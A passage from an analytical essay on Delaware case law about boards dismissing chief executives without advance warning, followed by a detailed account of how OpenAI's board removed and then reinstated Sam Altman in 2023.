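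The ruling in *Adlerstein v. Wertheimer* (2002) is the hardest of these to defend. The founder held more than 70% of the votes. His company couldn't meet its payroll, and an internal investigation had found him guilty of sexual harassment. The other two directors secretly lined up an investor and showed the founder the terms at the board meeting. They then outvoted him, gave the investor control and dismissed the founder. The judge undid the deal, even though he found that the directors had acted in good faith and that no bylaw required them to warn the founder.

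In *VGS v. Castiel* (2000), a limited liability company's agreement let a majority of its managers act by written consent. Two of the three managers used that power to merge the company into a new one that the chief executive didn't control, and the court held that they should have told him first. In *Fogel v. U.S. Energy Systems* (2007), the chief executive didn't control the votes. The judge ruled mainly that the directors had never held a proper meeting, but added that they should have warned him, because the bylaws would have let him call a shareholders' meeting to defend himself.

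### Klaassen v. Allegro: planning in private

Eldon Klaassen founded Allegro, a Dallas company that makes software for energy traders, in 1984. Investors put in $40 million in 2007 and 2008 and took two seats on a five-member board, alongside Klaassen and two outside directors. Allegro forecast revenue of $85 million for 2010 but took in less than $35 million. Two senior executives resigned and blamed Klaassen's management style. Justice Jacobs (2014), in *Klaassen v. Allegro Development, et al*, recounts that an outside director told Klaassen in the summer of 2012 that three votes could remove him, and that both outside directors warned him again in September.

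By mid-October the other four directors had decided to replace Klaassen with one of themselves, Raymond Hood. They held two preparatory calls and had a law firm draft the resolution. They agreed not to tell Klaassen, who still had access to the company's bank accounts, intellectual property and staff. On 1 November, before that day's regular board meeting, Hood emailed Klaassen a false reason for bringing in the company's top lawyer. Towards the end of the meeting the four asked Klaassen to leave, confirmed their decision in executive session, and told the lawyer and the finance chief. They then called Klaassen back and told him. The four voted to remove him, and he abstained.

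The Delaware Supreme Court upheld Klaassen's removal as chief executive. Because the board voted at a regular meeting, nobody had to tell him beforehand that it would consider removing him. The private calls didn't break any notice rule either, since the directors took no official action until they voted.

The court didn't decide whether Hood's false email was bad enough to undo the vote. It held that deception makes a board's action voidable, meaning it stands unless someone successfully challenges it. (A void action has no legal effect from the start.) A director can lose the right to challenge a voidable action by going along with it, and Klaassen had done so. He helped Hood settle in, negotiated to become a consultant, and signed a document taking Hood off the audit committee because employees couldn't serve on it. He didn't sue until seven months after the vote.

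Klaassen also alleged that Hood wanted his job and that the investors' two directors wanted to help their funds cash out. These charges were serious because only one other director voted against him. But no court ruled on them, because his conduct after the vote barred the whole claim. Jacobs added that Delaware courts don't approve of deception in running a company, so another board that sends an email like Hood's could lose if its chief executive objects promptly.

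Klaassen kept his board seat and his shares. He commented on Hood's employment contract and helped vet candidates for Hood's management team. He also told ExxonMobil, a major customer, that Allegro had become dysfunctional. Later he used his votes to remove one of the outside directors, and the Court of Chancery found that removal valid.

### Ambushes by the board, and of it

Alan Morelli ran OptimisCorp, which provided physical therapy services and software. A shareholder agreement effectively let him choose five of its nine directors. In October 2012, after an investigation that by Laster's account concluded he had engaged in sexual harassment, the board dismissed him at a special meeting. It also tried to amend the agreement to end his power to choose a majority. Morelli had guessed that the meeting would be about his job and came prepared to defend himself. There was no evidence that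 anyone had told him about the amendment, and some directors seem to have deliberately hidden it from him.

A temporary court order put Morelli back in office within five weeks, and a settlement cancelled the amendment. He then sued four directors for damages and lost. The trial judge thought a right to advance warning would make Morelli a "super-director" whose powers overrode the board's.

Chief Justice Strine (2016), in *Optimiscorp v. Waite*, upheld that result because Morelli couldn't prove any remaining harm, but he disliked the reasoning and was uncomfortable with the idea that a group of directors could "confer and sandbag a fellow director". He saw the question as whether every director, regardless of how many shares they held, should get fair and non-misleading notice of a special meeting's agenda. He expressly took no view on *Koch* and the three cases that followed it.

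A former chief executive of QLess, which makes queue-management software for retailers, ambushed its board. Alex Bäcker co-founded the company and owned most of its common stock, which elected two of the five directors. Early in 2019, staff complained of a toxic workplace. Justice Montgomery-Reeves (2021) recounts in *Backer v. Palisades Growth Capital* that a director told Bäcker to resign, and three days later two directors called a special meeting about his future. Bäcker responded by firing the company's president and appointing his own father in place of a director who had turned against him. The board was then split two to two, with one director undecided. It removed Bäcker as chief executive in June, after an outside law firm substantiated many of the complaints.

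Alex Bäcker kept his board seat after losing the chief executive's job. In November the board's independent director resigned. Another seat was already empty, so the only remaining directors were Bäcker, his father and Jeff Anderson, who represented an investor. The Bäckers now had two of the three votes, but they needed Anderson at the next meeting to make a quorum. Alex Bäcker secretly planned to dismiss the new chief executive and take the job back, while asking that same chief executive to send out the board papers "so that we may all do our homework". Anderson attended, objected to everything and lost each vote.

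The courts reversed the takeover. Bäcker would have had a better case if he had said nothing, but his email implied that he supported an agenda he meant to scrap. Montgomery-Reeves confirmed that directors needn't announce what they will raise at a regular meeting. However, they may not mislead a colleague into attending a regular or special meeting, whether by lying or by a deceptive omission.

In October 2025 the Court of Chancery applied these principles in *Ghatty v. Mudili*. According to Keith Walter, a Delaware lawyer, the case involved a private company with five directors, including its president. The president gave about a month's notice of the company's first in-person board meeting. The detailed agenda included "recognition and role expansion" for another director, who was also an officer. That director and another who was also an officer said they were too busy to attend. The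 other three directors met anyway and removed them as officers.

The notice satisfied the bylaws, which required only three days' warning and no statement of purpose. But the judge called it a "bait-and-switch" and held that both were still officers. The majority argued that fair notice would have changed nothing, since two directors can't outvote three. The judge rejected this because fair notice is meant to let directors really deliberate. It is less clear whether the judge would have upheld a notice with no agenda.

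A chief executive has less protection at a regular meeting. The court found no deception in *Robnett v. Lithos Industries* (2024), where the chief executive had circulated his own agenda and begun working through it when the other directors proposed dismissing him and voted to do so.

### Market Basket

On 20 April 2026 Laster upheld the dismissal of Arthur T. Demoulas, who had run Market Basket, a New England grocery chain with ninety stores and almost $8 billion in annual revenue. Demoulas was not a director, so he couldn't complain that fellow directors had moved against him without warning at a board meeting. He argued instead that the other directors had mistreated his two allies on the board and acted in bad faith to please his three sisters, who together owned about 60% of the shares.

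Fear of a repeat of 2014 drove the case. That year an earlier board dismissed Demoulas, and a staff walkout and customer boycott nearly bankrupted the company. The crisis ended when he and his sisters bought out their cousins for $1.6 billion. Starting in 2019, the sisters put three outside directors on the five-member board. In August 2024 the three gave Demoulas a list of requests, including forward-looking budgets, board approval of projects above $10 million, and a successor who wasn't one of his children. He made no real progress on any of them. In January 2025 he asked each director in turn whether they would fire him.

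In spring 2025 the directors heard from Demoulas's nephew, who worked for the company, that lieutenants were telling store managers to be ready to choose sides. A retired executive had heard the same. Then they learned that Demoulas had, without asking the board, paid staff $15 million in bonuses to thank them for 2014. On 16 May they formed an executive committee that had all the board's powers and included only themselves, shutting out Bill Shea, Demoulas's last ally on the board. Later that month they suspended Demoulas with pay, along with several relatives and lieutenants, and ordered an inquiry. They dismissed him in September, after the inquiry reported and mediation failed.

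Demoulas objected that the directors had acted on rumours before investigating. One director, Jay Hachigian, admitted that he had no way to judge whether the reports were credible. Laster answered that boards aren't bound by the rules of evidence, that gathering information takes time, and that how much to gather is a business judgment. His reasoning is easier to accept for a paid suspension than for a dismissal, because a suspended chief executive can come back if the inquiry clears him. Demoulas's dismissal followed a 36-page report based on interviews with directors and 24 current and former employees.

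One weakness of the inquiry was that Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that ran it, was already advising the three directors on how to deal with Demoulas. The firm later represented them in this lawsuit. Two former federal prosecutors led the work, and Demoulas never disputed the conclusions. Still, the conclusions would have been harder to attack if they had come from a firm with no other role in the dispute.

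On Shea's exclusion, Laster wrote that a majority acts in bad faith if it forms a committee merely out of hostility to a colleague. These directors had a rational reason, which was that Shea would pass what he heard to Demoulas. They might have been wrong about him, but an honest and rational belief was enough. A committee with the board's full powers becomes harder to defend the longer it shuts someone out, especially once the original reason has gone. (He counted five months of exclusion here, though his own dates put the committee's creation and Shea's removal from the board less than three months apart.)

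Demoulas also complained that the majority had hidden the list of requests from one of his allies until the meeting began, and had replaced Shea as chair. Laster held that the majority could stay silent about these subjects beforehand because both meetings were regular ones. Demoulas needed to show that they had made a false statement, or a partial one that implied these subjects wouldn't come up. The closest example was Hachigian calling a closed session "a family matter" to justify excluding the company secretary, who was also Demoulas's personal lawyer. Laster thought this was loosely true, since the chief executive's performance is a family matter in a family company.

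Laster wrote that directors may talk to each other and to shareholders between meetings, but may not decide a matter so completely that the meeting becomes a formality. That is hard to reconcile with Allegro, where four directors had made their decision two weeks before the vote and told two managers before they told Klaassen. The Supreme Court held only that they had taken no official action before the vote. A cautious board would let the chief executive respond before it votes and be willing to change its mind.

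### Did Laster overrule the older cases?

ArentFox Schiff's *No Advance Notice Required* overstates the ruling when it says the court "expressly overruled" earlier decisions giving chief executives a right to warning. Laster wrote that in his view *Koch*, *VGS*, *Adlerstein* and *Fogel* were wrongly decided and should be regarded as overruled, because the Supreme Court has since treated them as cases about deception. A trial judge can refuse to follow such decisions but can't overrule them for everyone else. The Supreme Court has overruled only the suggestion that deception makes a board's action void, and in the QLess case it cited *Koch* and *Adlerstein* as good examples of courts stepping in.

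*Delaware Court of Chancery Upholds CEO Termination Under the Business Judgment Rule* (Barnard, Lindemuth and colleagues, 2026) correctly presents the point as the judge's own view. He has held it since at least 2013, when he questioned the four cases in an opinion in the Klaassen litigation. That opinion used the term "super-director", which Strine later called tendentious.

Goodwin's *There's Only One Boss* advises boards that they owe a chief executive no special warning just because he could fight back. That advice is sound for regular meetings, but it would be unwise to rely on it for special meetings until the Delaware Supreme Court rules on the question. The Market Basket case won't give the court that chance if Particle.news' *Arthur Demoulas Declines to Appeal Delaware Ruling Upholding His Firing* is right that Demoulas has let the decision stand.

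### Papers and legal advice

Each director is normally entitled to the same information as the others. According to a summary Strine quotes, directors must get notice of meetings, a chance to speak, and access to whatever they need for the job, including the company's staff and agents. Holm keeps these rights while she remains a director, even after the board dismisses her as chief executive.

Legal advice causes the most trouble because a lawyer who advises the board has every director as a client, so the other directors ordinarily can't withhold the advice from one of them. Under *Kalisman v. Friedman*, they can if the director agreed to it beforehand, if the board openly formed a committee to take the advice, or if the director was obviously in a dispute with the company.

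Boards find it difficult to keep both their legal advice and the dispute secret from a chief executive who is also a director. Suppose the other six directors quietly ask the company's usual law firm how to dismiss Holm. She may well have a right to read the firm's advice, because she hasn't agreed to be excluded from it, there is no committee, and she doesn't know about the dispute. If the board openly forms a committee, it can protect the advice, but Holm will know that something is happening.

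Allegro's outside directors took advice from a firm that represented them, not the whole board. Market Basket's three directors hired lawyers for themselves and the company before the board authorised it. Laster thought this technically exceeded their powers, but the board approved the hiring afterwards.

Once Holm threatens to sue over her dismissal, the dispute is obvious and the board can withhold the advice it receives about the dispute from her. It must still give her next year's budget, which she needs as a director. If the board withholds too much, she can ask a court for the information and possibly for a delay while she reads it. The court went further in a dispute involving Jason Kalisman, a director of the hotel company Morgans. He had voted against a plan to restructure the company's finances, and in a related case the court temporarily blocked the plan because of inadequate notice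 and other failures of process.

The chief executive must be candid with the other directors too. A judgment that Laster quotes describes a chief executive's one-to-one talks with directors as "a sign of a CEO seeking to control a process", because the directors can't hear each other's questions. The same applies if Holm calls her colleagues one by one before they vote on whether to remove her.

### How much warning is fair?

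The main reason to warn a chief executive is that the other directors may be wrong. Their information may come from people who would gain from his departure. Demoulas said this of his nephew, and Klaassen said it of Hood. Strine adds that founders and investors bargain for the right to appoint directors, and that people would be less willing to invest in companies if boards could take that right away by stealth. He worries less about a founder who uses a warning to install friendlier directors, because shareholders can sue those directors if they put him ahead of the company.

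The argument against warning a chief executive that he may be removed rests on what chief executives have done with a warning. Bäcker replaced a hostile director with his father. Demoulas's dismissal in 2014 set off a walkout that closed the stores, and Allegro's directors worried about the company's bank accounts and intellectual property. Adlerstein's company might have run out of money while he rearranged its board. Laster argues that advance notice gives someone who can replace the board an advantage, rather than making the contest fair.

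A founder who controls the votes can often undo a surprise dismissal, as Morelli's quick return suggests. Surprise has a lasting effect mainly when the board also takes away his control, as the directors did in *VGS* and *Adlerstein* and tried to do at OptimisCorp. It would therefore make sense to let a board keep quiet before a regular meeting about a plan to dismiss him, but require it to be open about any plan to change who controls the company. Strine leans this way, since he objected to the hidden amendment and not to the dismissal that Morelli saw coming, but no Delaware court has made this distinction a rule.

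Where the chief executive doesn't control the votes, the risk is what he might do with staff and data. A paid suspension lets the board cut off his access first and hear him before making a final decision. But suspending him may not restrain his allies. After Demoulas's suspension, his spokesperson's firm set up a website that published the directors' contact details, and the directors received death threats. Two suspended lieutenants visited more than 25 company properties to rally employees.

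Taken together, the cases support the following rules, unless the bylaws or a shareholders' agreement require more.

| How the board acts | What directors may leave unsaid | What they may not say |
|---|---|---|
| Regular meeting | That they plan to propose the dismissal | Anything false or half-true that misleads a director into attending or staying away |
| Special meeting | How they expect to vote; leaving out the dismissal itself is risky, even if the bylaws require no stated purpose | An agenda that disguises the dismissal as other business |
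| Written consent | Very little, since every director must sign the resolution | Anything false about what the resolution does |

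## How OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023

On 16 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors signed a document dismissing Sam Altman as chief executive. A Delaware board can't normally use a written consent to dismiss a colleague who objects, because every director must sign it, but OpenAI's bylaws allowed its board to avoid this requirement. The four directors told Altman on a video call the next day, about an hour or less before they told the public.

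OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2023 the nonprofit's board controlled a group of for-profit companies in which Microsoft and others had invested billions of dollars. These investors had no say in OpenAI's governance (Fortune, 2023), so they couldn't vote out directors.

Most of the detailed evidence about the removal comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder who left the board in 2018, accused OpenAI of abandoning its founding purpose. Several people involved gave sworn depositions in 2025, and some testified at the trial in spring 2026. Musk's lawyers had reason to emphasize Altman's dishonesty, and OpenAI's lawyers the old board's mistakes.

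### Six directors, two of them targets

Four directors acted against Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and board chair. One was Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and the only other executive on the board. Fortune (2023) listed the other three, all outsiders, as Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

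The board had nine members at the start of 2023. Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist, left early in the year. Shivon Zilis, another venture capitalist, resigned on 23 March, and Will Hurd, a former congressman, resigned on 13 July, according to Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*.

On a board of nine or eight, a majority is five, so the four who removed Altman would have been one vote short. On a board of seven, a majority is four, so they had enough votes as soon as Zilis left, if they had agreed by then. After Hurd left, the board had six members and a majority was still four, but now all four had to agree, because the only other directors were the two they wanted to remove.

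Sutskever had been waiting for these departures. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* of 1 October 2025, he agrees under oath that he held off until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. He had thought about replacing Altman for at least a year, but it hadn't seemed feasible.

### What the bylaws allowed

OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which the nonprofit filed with California's attorney general, includes the bylaws it adopted in January 2016. Under these bylaws, every director is also a "member" of the nonprofit, a role roughly like that of a shareholder in a company. Only the members can elect or remove directors, and they need no reason to remove one. They can do it without a meeting or prior notice if enough of them sign to pass the motion had all members been present and voting, which means four signatures when there are six members.

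The same people have much less freedom when they act as a board. The board can dismiss the chief executive without a meeting only if every director consents in writing. Any two directors can call a special meeting, but all the directors must get at least 48 hours' notice by telephone or email. The notice only needs to give the date, place and time, so it needn't mention a dismissal.

The four could avoid needing Altman's consent by acting in two steps. They would first sign a consent, as members, removing Altman and Brockman from the board. They would then be the entire board and could unanimously sign a second consent dismissing Altman as chief executive. If they had left Brockman on the board, they would have needed his signature too, which may be part of the reason they took away his board seat while offering to keep him as president.

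| Method | Warning to Altman | Votes needed | Could one of the four have blocked it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members sign to remove him from the board | None | 4 of 6 | Yes |
| The six directors sign to dismiss him as chief executive | He would have to sign too | 6 of 6 | Yes |
| A board meeting at which all six stay | 48 hours | 4 of 6 | Yes |
| A board meeting that Altman and Brockman leave before the vote | 48 hours | 3 of 4 | Only by leaving too, which would break the quorum |

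If Altman and Brockman had recused themselves at a meeting, the other four directors could have removed Altman even if one of them voted no. But the four could not count on those recusals, and either way, calling a meeting would have given Altman two days' warning.

Accounts of the date differ. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, reports that the four signed the document on 16 November. Loeber describes two surprise board meetings on 17 November, one that removed Altman and another, minutes later, that removed Brockman. Surprise meetings would have been unlawful under the 2016 bylaws because neither man had 48 hours' notice. Most likely, the four finished the paperwork on the 16th and used the calls on the 17th to announce it. But if the document dealt only with Altman's job, and he and Brockman were still directors when the others signed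 it, it lacked two required signatures.

The directors had probably amended the bylaws by 2023. The 2016 bylaws allow no more than seven directors and make the president the chief executive, but in 2023 two different men held those positions. Press reports of the firing still described a power to remove directors without warning by majority written consent. Oddly, the nonprofit has no members under its original charter of December 2015. Altman returned within days and never tested any of these provisions in court.

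### Building the case in private

Complaints about Altman's management went back at least to September 2022. According to Field, chief technology officer Mira Murati complained in a document that month of "constant panic" and pressure to keep changing priorities. She apparently gave the document directly to Altman.

The outside directors had complaints of their own, mostly about what Altman told them. A newsletter article, *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, lists several. In winter 2022 he told the board that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4, OpenAI's new model. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. Altman also didn't mention a test in India, where Microsoft had tried out GPT-4 without clearing it with the committee. The directors were also surprised to find that he personally owned OpenAI's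 startup fund, though he said he made nothing from it.

Toner testified that Altman's removal had no single cause. She described "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight (Fortune, 2026). According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley spoke of growing doubts about whether the nonprofit's board was really overseeing the for-profit business, when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise.

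Sutskever discussed Altman with the three outsiders, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked Sutskever whether he had screenshots. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo, and on its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and pitting them against one another. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo to the three outsiders as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

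It is less clear who started the effort to remove Altman. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), Sutskever testified at the trial that he had gathered evidence for the board for about a year. In his deposition, he had said that he considered the idea for a year and collected the screenshots after the outside directors asked for them. According to the newsletter, Murati, Toner and Sutskever all documented Altman's conduct. In April 2026, the New Yorker reported that Sutskever and others had compiled about 70 pages at the board's request, a figure that may include the Brockman memo. If the outside directors asked for the evidence, they were at least beginning an inquiry, but if Sutskever brought them a case he had been preparing for a year, they needed to be more wary of it.

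New York Times reporter Isaac (2024) revealed that Murati also went to the board herself in the weeks before the firing. Murati testified that her concerns were purely about management, but Toner said that what Murati and Sutskever told the board had materially advanced its own concerns, and that Murati afterwards seemed uninterested in telling her staff so.

In October 2023 Toner co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with that of Anthropic, a rival lab founded by former OpenAI staff. Altman was furious. Toner said in 2024 that he then lied to other directors to get her off the board (Fortune 2024). According to press accounts, he falsely claimed that McCauley wanted her gone. Toner said the directors were already discussing Altman's future by then, so in her view the episode confirmed their existing distrust.

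Altman may have lied about McCauley, but Sutskever testified that he himself had discussed Toner's removal with Altman and, at least at one point, supported it. He thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish such an article. Within weeks, he and Toner signed the same document.

At about noon in San Francisco on 17 November, the board told Altman on a video call that he was fired. Sutskever told Brockman about the firing on a separate call within half an hour. The board then announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it, and that Murati would become interim chief executive.

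### No hearing and little inquiry

In effect, the other four directors imposed full recusal on Altman and Brockman without telling them. Neither saw the papers, joined the discussion or voted. Excluding Altman from the decision was reasonable, since it was about his own job. But a board can still hear from a recused director before it decides. The IRS's model policy for charities lets a conflicted director speak before leaving the room.

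A hearing might have been useful even though the directors no longer believed Altman. Records show whether a committee approved one GPT-4 feature or three and who owned a fund, and Altman could have tried to explain why he had told the directors something else. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported that he said at the trial that there had been "misunderstandings", denied trying to deceive the board and said he hadn't been aware of some of the accusations.

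The memo needed checking more than anything else in the case. In it, Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator, the startup investor Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever got this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, but he didn't ask Lightcap about it. He also wrote, again on Murati's word, that Brockman had essentially been fired from a previous employer, and he didn't ask Brockman about that either.

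In the memo, Sutskever also accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, thought about safety review of the GPT-4 Turbo model. Sutskever never spoke to Kwon and didn't know whether the review had taken place. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he hadn't interviewed any of the people he named, he answered, "It didn't occur to me." He had suggested in the memo that the board might talk to certain employees, but he didn't know whether anyone had. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this."

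Sutskever's testimony calls for some caution because he still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he gave it, and he thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. But his answers were embarrassing to him, and he had little to gain by inventing them.

Murati has since backed up some of the memo's claims. In recorded testimony played at the trial, she said Altman had undermined her and set executives against one another, according to Futurism's *Under Oath* (2026). Her testimony makes the memo's general picture more believable, but not the stories she had only heard from others. The board could easily have obtained a first-hand account from her, since she was already talking to the directors.

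The best defence of the outside directors is that they didn't depend on the memo. Their main charge was that Altman had misled them, and they didn't need an investigator to find out what he had told them. Even so, they were witnesses and complainants as well as judges, much like the College of Physicians' censors in *Dr. Bonham's Case*. An uninvolved law firm could have tested their recollections along with Sutskever's. Market Basket's directors at least suspended Arthur Demoulas and had lawyers interview employees before they dismissed him. OpenAI hired a firm to investigate only after the firing had failed.

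### The accusers' own stakes

Sutskever had the most serious conflict. According to press accounts, Altman had reduced Sutskever's role in October 2023, and Sutskever had complained to several directors. In his memo, he said Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. This was one of the few charges he could make from first-hand knowledge, and it concerned his own position.

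On the other hand, he had been thinking about Altman's removal for a year, so the change in his role can't have given him the idea. He also had a financial reason to leave Altman in place. According to evidence from the lawsuit, his vested OpenAI shares were worth about $4 billion, and a botched dismissal could have destroyed much of that value. He testified that he hadn't worried about losing it.

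D'Angelo's company, Quora, had announced an AI chat platform called Poe in February 2023, as CNBC's *Sam Altman’s back. Here’s who’s on the new OpenAI board* notes. On 6 November, ten days before the four signed, Altman unveiled customised versions of ChatGPT, which made OpenAI a more direct rival to Poe. That rivalry would have been a good reason for D'Angelo to stay out of decisions about OpenAI's products, but it is a much weaker reason to disqualify him from judging whether Altman had been honest. Removing Altman might have weakened a competitor, but D'Angelo reportedly played a major part in bringing Altman back a few days later, which is hard to explain if D'Angelo wanted to damage OpenAI.

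Toner stood to lose her seat if Altman stayed and got his way. OpenAI's lawyer also suggested a link to Anthropic through Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Holden Karnofsky, who had also been associated with it, is married to Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders. This link is too indirect to show much. Sutskever gave more substantial evidence, testifying that on the weekend after the firing the board discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He recalled Toner as the most supportive director. But he didn't know which side had approached the other first, the talks ended almost at once, and nothing in his testimony suggests that anyone had planned a merger before the firing.

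Murati had no vote, but she supplied most of the memo's evidence and replaced Altman as interim chief executive for the weekend. An investigator would have wanted to know whether she expected the job when she supplied the evidence.

These interests shouldn't all disqualify a director. If they did, only McCauley could have judged Altman, and a chief executive could protect himself by quarrelling with each director or launching products that compete with theirs. Toner's dispute with Altman was also part of the evidence, because she accused him of lying to get her removed from the board. If that dispute disqualified her, a director who caught the chief executive manipulating the board would lose her vote as a result.

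Sutskever's case is different, because he compiled the evidence, recommended the outcome and supplied the vote that made it possible. Ideally he would have given his evidence and abstained. But then only three of the six directors would have favoured removal, too few to act by consent or at a meeting that Altman and Brockman attended. The three outsiders could have decided the matter alone only if Altman and Brockman had agreed to leave a meeting and Sutskever had stayed to make a quorum. Otherwise, his recusal would have let the two men being judged block the decision.

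### Why the four kept it secret

When Musk's lawyer asked Sutskever why he hadn't sent Altman the memo, he answered that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". The vote count supports Sutskever's concern, because Altman could have blocked his removal by changing the mind of just one of the four directors who favored it, and one of them worked for him.

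Altman could also have used the same bylaw to remove any of the other directors without warning, if Brockman and two others had signed. Sutskever had at least once favoured removing Toner, and his signature would have been the third. If Toner is right that Altman was lying to the other directors about her at the time, he was looking for a fourth. If he had heard of the plan to remove him, he might have signed the paperwork to remove a director first, as Alex Bäcker did with a hostile director at QLess.

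The complaint against Altman made warning him even riskier. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among top executives* (2026) quotes Murati's concern that Altman was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another". A board that believes this about its chief executive has good reason not to give him two days to call the directors one at a time. The directors also had sources to protect, because Murati and Sutskever both reported to Altman, and one section of the memo accused him of subtly retaliating against Murati for her criticism.

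These are strong reasons, and I think they justify keeping the plan from Altman until the four directors had signed, but they don't justify much secrecy after that. Once he and Brockman were off the board, Altman couldn't use the bylaws to stop the four. They could have given him the charges in writing, told Microsoft and the senior staff what he had done, and named someone to investigate. Their public statement gave one general reason and no examples.

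### What the rush cost them

Sutskever wanted Altman out more than anyone, but he is also one of the harshest critics of how the board removed him. In his deposition, he called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. At the trial, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, he said the directors had also accepted "legal advice that wasn't very good". In the week of the firing, Fortune (2023) had also described the board as fairly small and inexperienced. The process could be rushed even though Sutskever had considered the idea for a year, because most of that year was spent waiting. The disputes with Toner and Sutskever, Murati's approach to the board and the signing all happened within a few weeks.

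The critics mainly argue that legal authority to dismiss a chief executive isn't enough to make the dismissal last. OpenAI's value lay largely in its staff, who could leave, and it depended on Microsoft for money and computing power, so the directors needed the staff and Microsoft to at least tolerate the decision. Sutskever testified that he hadn't expected the employees to feel strongly either way. Within three days, nearly all of them had threatened to quit in a letter that also attacked the board's process.

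Murati was best placed to persuade the staff, but the board hadn't secured her support. According to Toner, Murati said she would serve as interim chief executive only if the board could "legitimize" its decision, and didn't see that her own backing would do that. Toner's frustration is understandable, but the directors should have settled this with Murati before removing Altman. They had built much of their case on her evidence and were giving her the job, so they needed at least her public support.

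Even with a better process, the board might have had to reverse its decision. Many employees had shares to sell in a planned deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, which gave them a financial reason to want Altman back whatever an investigator found. Jason Schloetzer, a Georgetown business professor whom Fortune consulted, thought the nonprofit structure was sensible for OpenAI's original purpose but suspected that the pressure to make money from the technology was too great for that structure.

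The four directors had a less drastic option that would have kept the advantage of surprise. After removing Altman and Brockman from the board, they could have suspended Altman with pay, announced an outside investigation and promised him a hearing. This would have needed only the same four signatures. The staff might still have revolted, as Market Basket's did in 2014, but a request to wait a few weeks for the facts is easier to accept than a final decision with almost no explanation. Sutskever's second-hand stories could have been checked and, if necessary, discarded before anyone relied on them, and Altman's supporters would have had a harder time arguing that he never got to respond.

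## Bringing a chief executive back: OpenAI and Nvidia

Sam Altman had no seat on OpenAI's board when it agreed to rehire him in November 2023, and Jensen Huang had none on Nvidia's when it rehired him three years later. Neither man could vote on his own return or had a director's right to see the board's papers, which is formally about as complete as recusal gets. Both still had a lot of influence over the result, because someone outside the boardroom can affect who sits on the board and what happens if it refuses him.

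Suppose Ines Holm's board dismisses her and she also gives up her board seat. The next day, her best engineers say they will follow her to a rival, and the company's largest customer says it will too. Holm offers to come back if three of the six directors resign. None of the six has a personal stake in the decision, so the law would probably count them all as disinterested. But they have to choose between taking Holm back and risking the company's failure, and if they accept her offer, half of the directors who judged her will leave the board.

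If the engineers really would leave, the company is worth less without Holm, and directors who ignored that would be doing their job badly. But her value to the company is not evidence about whether she misled them over a safety test, and a board under this pressure can easily treat it as proof that she is honest.

### Five days of bargaining at OpenAI

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. *Race to reinstate Sam Altman as OpenAI CEO reaches impasse* (Chang, Ludlow and colleagues, 2023) reported that by Sunday a group of executives and investors was negotiating for his return. Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive two days earlier, was among the executives who wanted the directors to resign. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, led the talks between the factions. Altman was open to returning but wanted existing directors to go. The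 directors had agreed in principle to step down but hadn't yet done so, and were vetting possible successors.

That night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video-streaming company Twitch, and Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and Greg Brockman. The staff letter came out on Monday, and 745 of about 770 employees (97%) eventually signed it. They threatened to move to Microsoft unless every director resigned and the board reinstated Altman and Brockman. Ilya Sutskever, who had written the memo against Altman, signed the letter too. The employees also suggested two new directors: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Will Hurd, who had left OpenAI's board in July.

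The employees who threatened to quit wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs for all of them. This made their threat much easier to believe, since employees usually have to find other jobs before they quit.

The staff and investors had no vote at the nonprofit, so none of this had legal force. If the 2016 bylaws still applied, the four remaining directors were its only members, and electing new directors required three of their four signatures. Even with Sutskever, who had changed sides, any deal therefore needed the agreement of at least two of the three outsiders who had removed Altman (Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner).

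The board could have refused and let the staff go. According to the letter, it had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That could be true, because a charity devoted to making AI benefit humanity doesn't have to own a leading AI company. But the staff were going to keep building AI at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board could overrule anyone, so refusing might have hurt the mission as much as giving in.

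The two sides reached a deal on 21 November. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats, and Altman accepted an investigation. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, Taylor joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined.

In practice, the old directors and Altman each had a veto over the new board. Taylor and Summers later wrote that the former board had asked them to serve, which is formally right, but Altman could refuse to work for directors he disliked, and the staff had already put Taylor's name forward. The old directors kept one of their own on the board and kept Altman off it, while three of the four people who had dismissed him left. This was much better than letting Altman pick his own judges, but a chief executive accused of misleading his board shouldn't normally have a veto over who replaces it.

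Taylor and Summers also joined the board under an agreement that already included Altman's return. They could investigate him, but deciding against him would mean dismissing him again, in front of the same staff.

### What WilmerHale did and found

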